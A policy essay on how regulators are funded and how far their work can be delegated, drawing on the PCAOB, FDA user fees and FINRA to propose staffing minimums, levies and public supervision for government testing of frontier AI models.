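On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, decided that closing the PCAOB was a change of policy rather than a budget measure. The closure therefore needed 60 votes, a threshold that Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd rule wall in Senate* (2025) called almost certainly unworkable. A week later, Senate Republicans left the proposal out of their next draft, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Escapes GOP Bid to Scrap the Enron-era Agency* (2025).

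Accountants needed only a letter to stop the old board's reviews, but ending the PCAOB required an act of Congress. The PCAOB survived because its opponents lacked the votes to overcome a Senate rule. The levy did not save it, because Congress could have ended the levy too.

The plan would also have moved the work to another public body, not to private firms. There is a reasonable case for a merger, since the SEC already approves the PCAOB's standards and budget. The *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act Section by Section*, from the Office of Rep. Wagner, describes a separate bill that would make the board an office of the SEC but keep the levy to pay for it. The office would lose control of its budget, but the SEC would still have money for the inspections.

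### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB set its 2026 budget at $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817. Its levy on companies fell by 18.4 percent to $306 million. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the levy "functions as a tax" and that the board therefore had to be careful with the money (SEC (2026)).

The cut was smaller than it appeared, because the PCAOB was already spending about 6 percent less than its 2025 budget. The new budget was only 3.7 percent below what it expected to spend that year. In its budget statement, the board promised that it would still carry out all legally required inspections of public company auditors. It had reason to sound confident when defending its own budget, but these figures do not suggest that it was severely underfunded.

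The decline has continued, however. In November 2026 the PCAOB adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still had to approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC approves it, the budget will have fallen by about 12 percent in two years, before adjusting for inflation.

The SEC also chooses the board's members. In January 2026 it appointed three new members and a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had worked at the large audit firm EY for forty years (SEC (2026)). In June the board proposed to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso (2026), *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Logothetis also planned to revise how the board inspects firms (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the board planned to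 close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

Some of these changes may be improvements. A former auditor probably knows where audits go wrong, and a new inspection method could find more faults with fewer people. But someone who can appoint an oversight body's leaders can weaken its rules without touching its budget, and a levy doesn't prevent that.

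Some of the PCAOB's work may still move to the SEC, which would also keep it in the public sector. The SEC has formed its own group to investigate violations of auditing standards. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) interprets this as a possible sign that the SEC will replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer against auditors, though the SEC has not said so.

### Deadlines in exchange for drug fees

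Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged pharmaceutical companies fees that help pay for reviewing new drugs. Congress renews the fees every five years, and the FDA commits to targets for how quickly it will finish reviews. The fees paid for more reviewers, and reviews became much faster.

A regulator can review faster without being more lenient if it has enough staff. If a review takes 60 months of one person's work, three people need 20 months to finish it and six people need ten. If the target is ten months but the fees pay for only five people, they can do only 50 months of work by the deadline, so they must either miss it or leave out a sixth of the review. Fee funding is therefore safest when the money for staff grows at least as fast as the promised speed of review.

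A company seeking to sell a drug in the United States cannot switch to a more lenient regulator the way New York drivers could switch garages. Pressure on the FDA comes instead from the industry as a whole, which can ask for faster decisions each time the fees come up for renewal. Researchers could test whether this pressure has made the FDA too accommodating by comparing the later safety of drugs approved just before a deadline with that of similar drugs approved at other times. Comparing review times alone would not answer the question.

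The same risk would arise if developers paid a public body to test each AI model and could insist on a result by the planned release date. Developers would have less leverage over the body if they owed a levy regardless of what it tested or how long the tests took.

### Limits on what a regulator can hand over

A well-funded regulator can still hand its work to private bodies, so a government may also want rules about what must stay in public hands. American law already has such a principle, the private nondelegation doctrine. It requires a government agency to keep the final say over a private regulator's rules and enforcement decisions, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

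Regulators need more than the final say. The Federal Aviation Administration had it over the 737 MAX, but left Boeing's employees to judge most of the evidence. A stronger rule would list the tasks that officials must do themselves. Stein and colleagues suggest how to choose these tasks. They found that public bodies tend to be more involved in audits when an accident could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the auditors need sensitive information, and the firm's claims are expensive to verify. On these grounds, an AI law might reserve for public staff the tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

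A ban on delegation does not give the public body any more inspectors. If the public body cannot do a test and nobody else may do it, the test will not happen. A list of tasks reserved for the public body therefore needs a minimum staffing level that grows with the industry.

Suppose six developers each release four frontier models a year, and public testers must examine every model for four dangers. If testing one model for one danger takes 12 people two weeks, the work takes 2,304 person-weeks a year, or about 58 people each testing for 40 weeks. The administration's 2027 request for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre came to about $472,000 per new post. At that rate, 58 people would cost about $27 million a year. If developers released twice as many models, the minimum staff would rise to about 115 people.

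A body could meet such a minimum with trainees, as the savings regulators in Dallas did after most of their supervisors resigned. The law could also require a share of technical specialists, who make up more than 70 percent of the FDA's auditing teams, according to Stein and colleagues. Or it could require a certain amount of work instead of a number of staff. The PCAOB must inspect some audit firms every year and others every three years, and it kept to this schedule when it planned its 2026 cuts. A legal schedule gives routine inspections a deadline, which they usually lack. But it guarantees only the number of inspections, and an understaffed body can make each one less thorough.

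A legislature can also fail to fund the minimum public staff it has set. One remedy is to bar the government from approving new private auditors while the public staff is below that minimum. Developers that wanted more private auditors would then have a reason to support the public body's budget. They could fairly complain about delays they did not cause, so the law should let existing auditors keep working.

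Money for back-checks needs protection too, because a repeat inspection is easy to postpone. Suppose private auditors did the 96 tests in the example, and the government reserved $10 million a year for repeating some of them. Each repeat would take 24 weeks of work and cost about $283,000, so the money would pay for about 35, more than a third of the tests. A reserve makes it harder to move staff in an emergency, so the law could let the body borrow from the reserve if the body published its reasons and made up the missed back-checks the following year.

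### A levy on AI developers

A levy could pay for all of this at little cost to the companies. If frontier developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million, ten times what Congress gave the Commerce Department's testing centre for 2026. A developer with revenue of $40 billion would pay $40 million, while one with revenue of $50 million would owe $50,000, and the government could exempt the smaller developer without losing much money.

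A fixed-percentage levy has the advantage of growing with the industry, but it gives the public body a financial interest in the industry's sales. If the body delayed a model that would have earned $5 billion, it would lose $5 million, the cost of about ten of its staff. A better design would set the total according to the number of tests the law requires, then divide the bill among developers in proportion to their revenue. The delayed developer would pay a smaller share and its competitors a larger one, but the body would receive the same amount.

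The PCAOB's experience suggests another objection, which is that the government could still cut an AI levy whenever it liked. If the White House had to approve the budget each year, it could punish a testing body for publishing unwelcome results. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the formula into law, so that only a new law could lower the levy. Congress could still close the body if it were determined to, but the body's opponents would at least have to vote in public.

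Stein and colleagues recommend funding both public testing institutes and outside auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees. A body that received $50 million from each source would lose a quarter of its budget if Congress halved its contribution, and would keep operating on the rest. Public money is also fairer for some of the work. For example, the Commerce Department's testing centre has to evaluate Chinese models, and American developers could reasonably ask why they should pay for that.

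When a levy and public money both fund the body, legislators may treat new fees as a reason to spend less. If the levy raised another $20 million and Congress then cut its own share by $20 million, the body would have no more money and would depend more on developers. To prevent this, the law could allow the higher levy only if the public contribution at least kept pace with inflation. A later Congress could remove that condition, but it would have to do so openly.

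### An industry body under government supervision

Thomas proposes to let AI developers regulate one another under the supervision of a public agency. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American securities brokers must join. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, examines them, and can fine them or bar them from the business. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

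Under his proposal, Congress would create a new supervising agency and make large developers join an industry body, which would probably grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. Developers' fees would fund the body, so it would not need annual appropriations and could offer market salaries. The body could require tests before a release, suspend a model and fine its developer. Because every large developer would have to follow the same rules, none would lose business by being more careful than the others.

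Unlike the old arrangement in accounting, this one would make membership compulsory, so a developer could not stop paying. But each member would have a seat on the board, and a board that sets the budget can keep it low. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members. With that many on the board, the body would need at least 13 independent directors to give outsiders the majority that the SEC currently requires of the bodies it supervises.

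Thomas responds to concerns about capture by arguing that every kind of regulation faces this risk, including today's, in which technology companies lobby largely out of public view. He adds that his proposed industry body would have to make its rules through a public process, and that a dozen members would be much easier to watch than 3,000 brokers. These are fair points, but a dozen powerful companies could also find it easier to agree among themselves, so the supervising agency would have to be willing and able to overrule them.

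Thomas would let minor rule changes, including updates to safety tests, take effect immediately and give the agency a limited time to suspend them. In finance, the SEC has 60 days to reverse such changes. If an agency had too few specialists to notice in time that a new test was easier to pass, the weaker test would stand. A shortage of public staff would therefore transfer decisions to the industry. Thomas says fees would fund the industry body but does not explain how the agency would be funded. One solution would be to give the agency a share of those fees, fixed by law.

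A bill before Congress would move FINRA's rule-writing, examinations and enforcement to the SEC, though it has made little progress, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*. The bill's supporters want to bring oversight of brokers fully into public hands. But FINRA carries out thousands of examinations a year, and hundreds of employees left the SEC in the year before the hearing. Unless Congress also moved FINRA's fees to the SEC, the agency would take over the work without the staff to do it.
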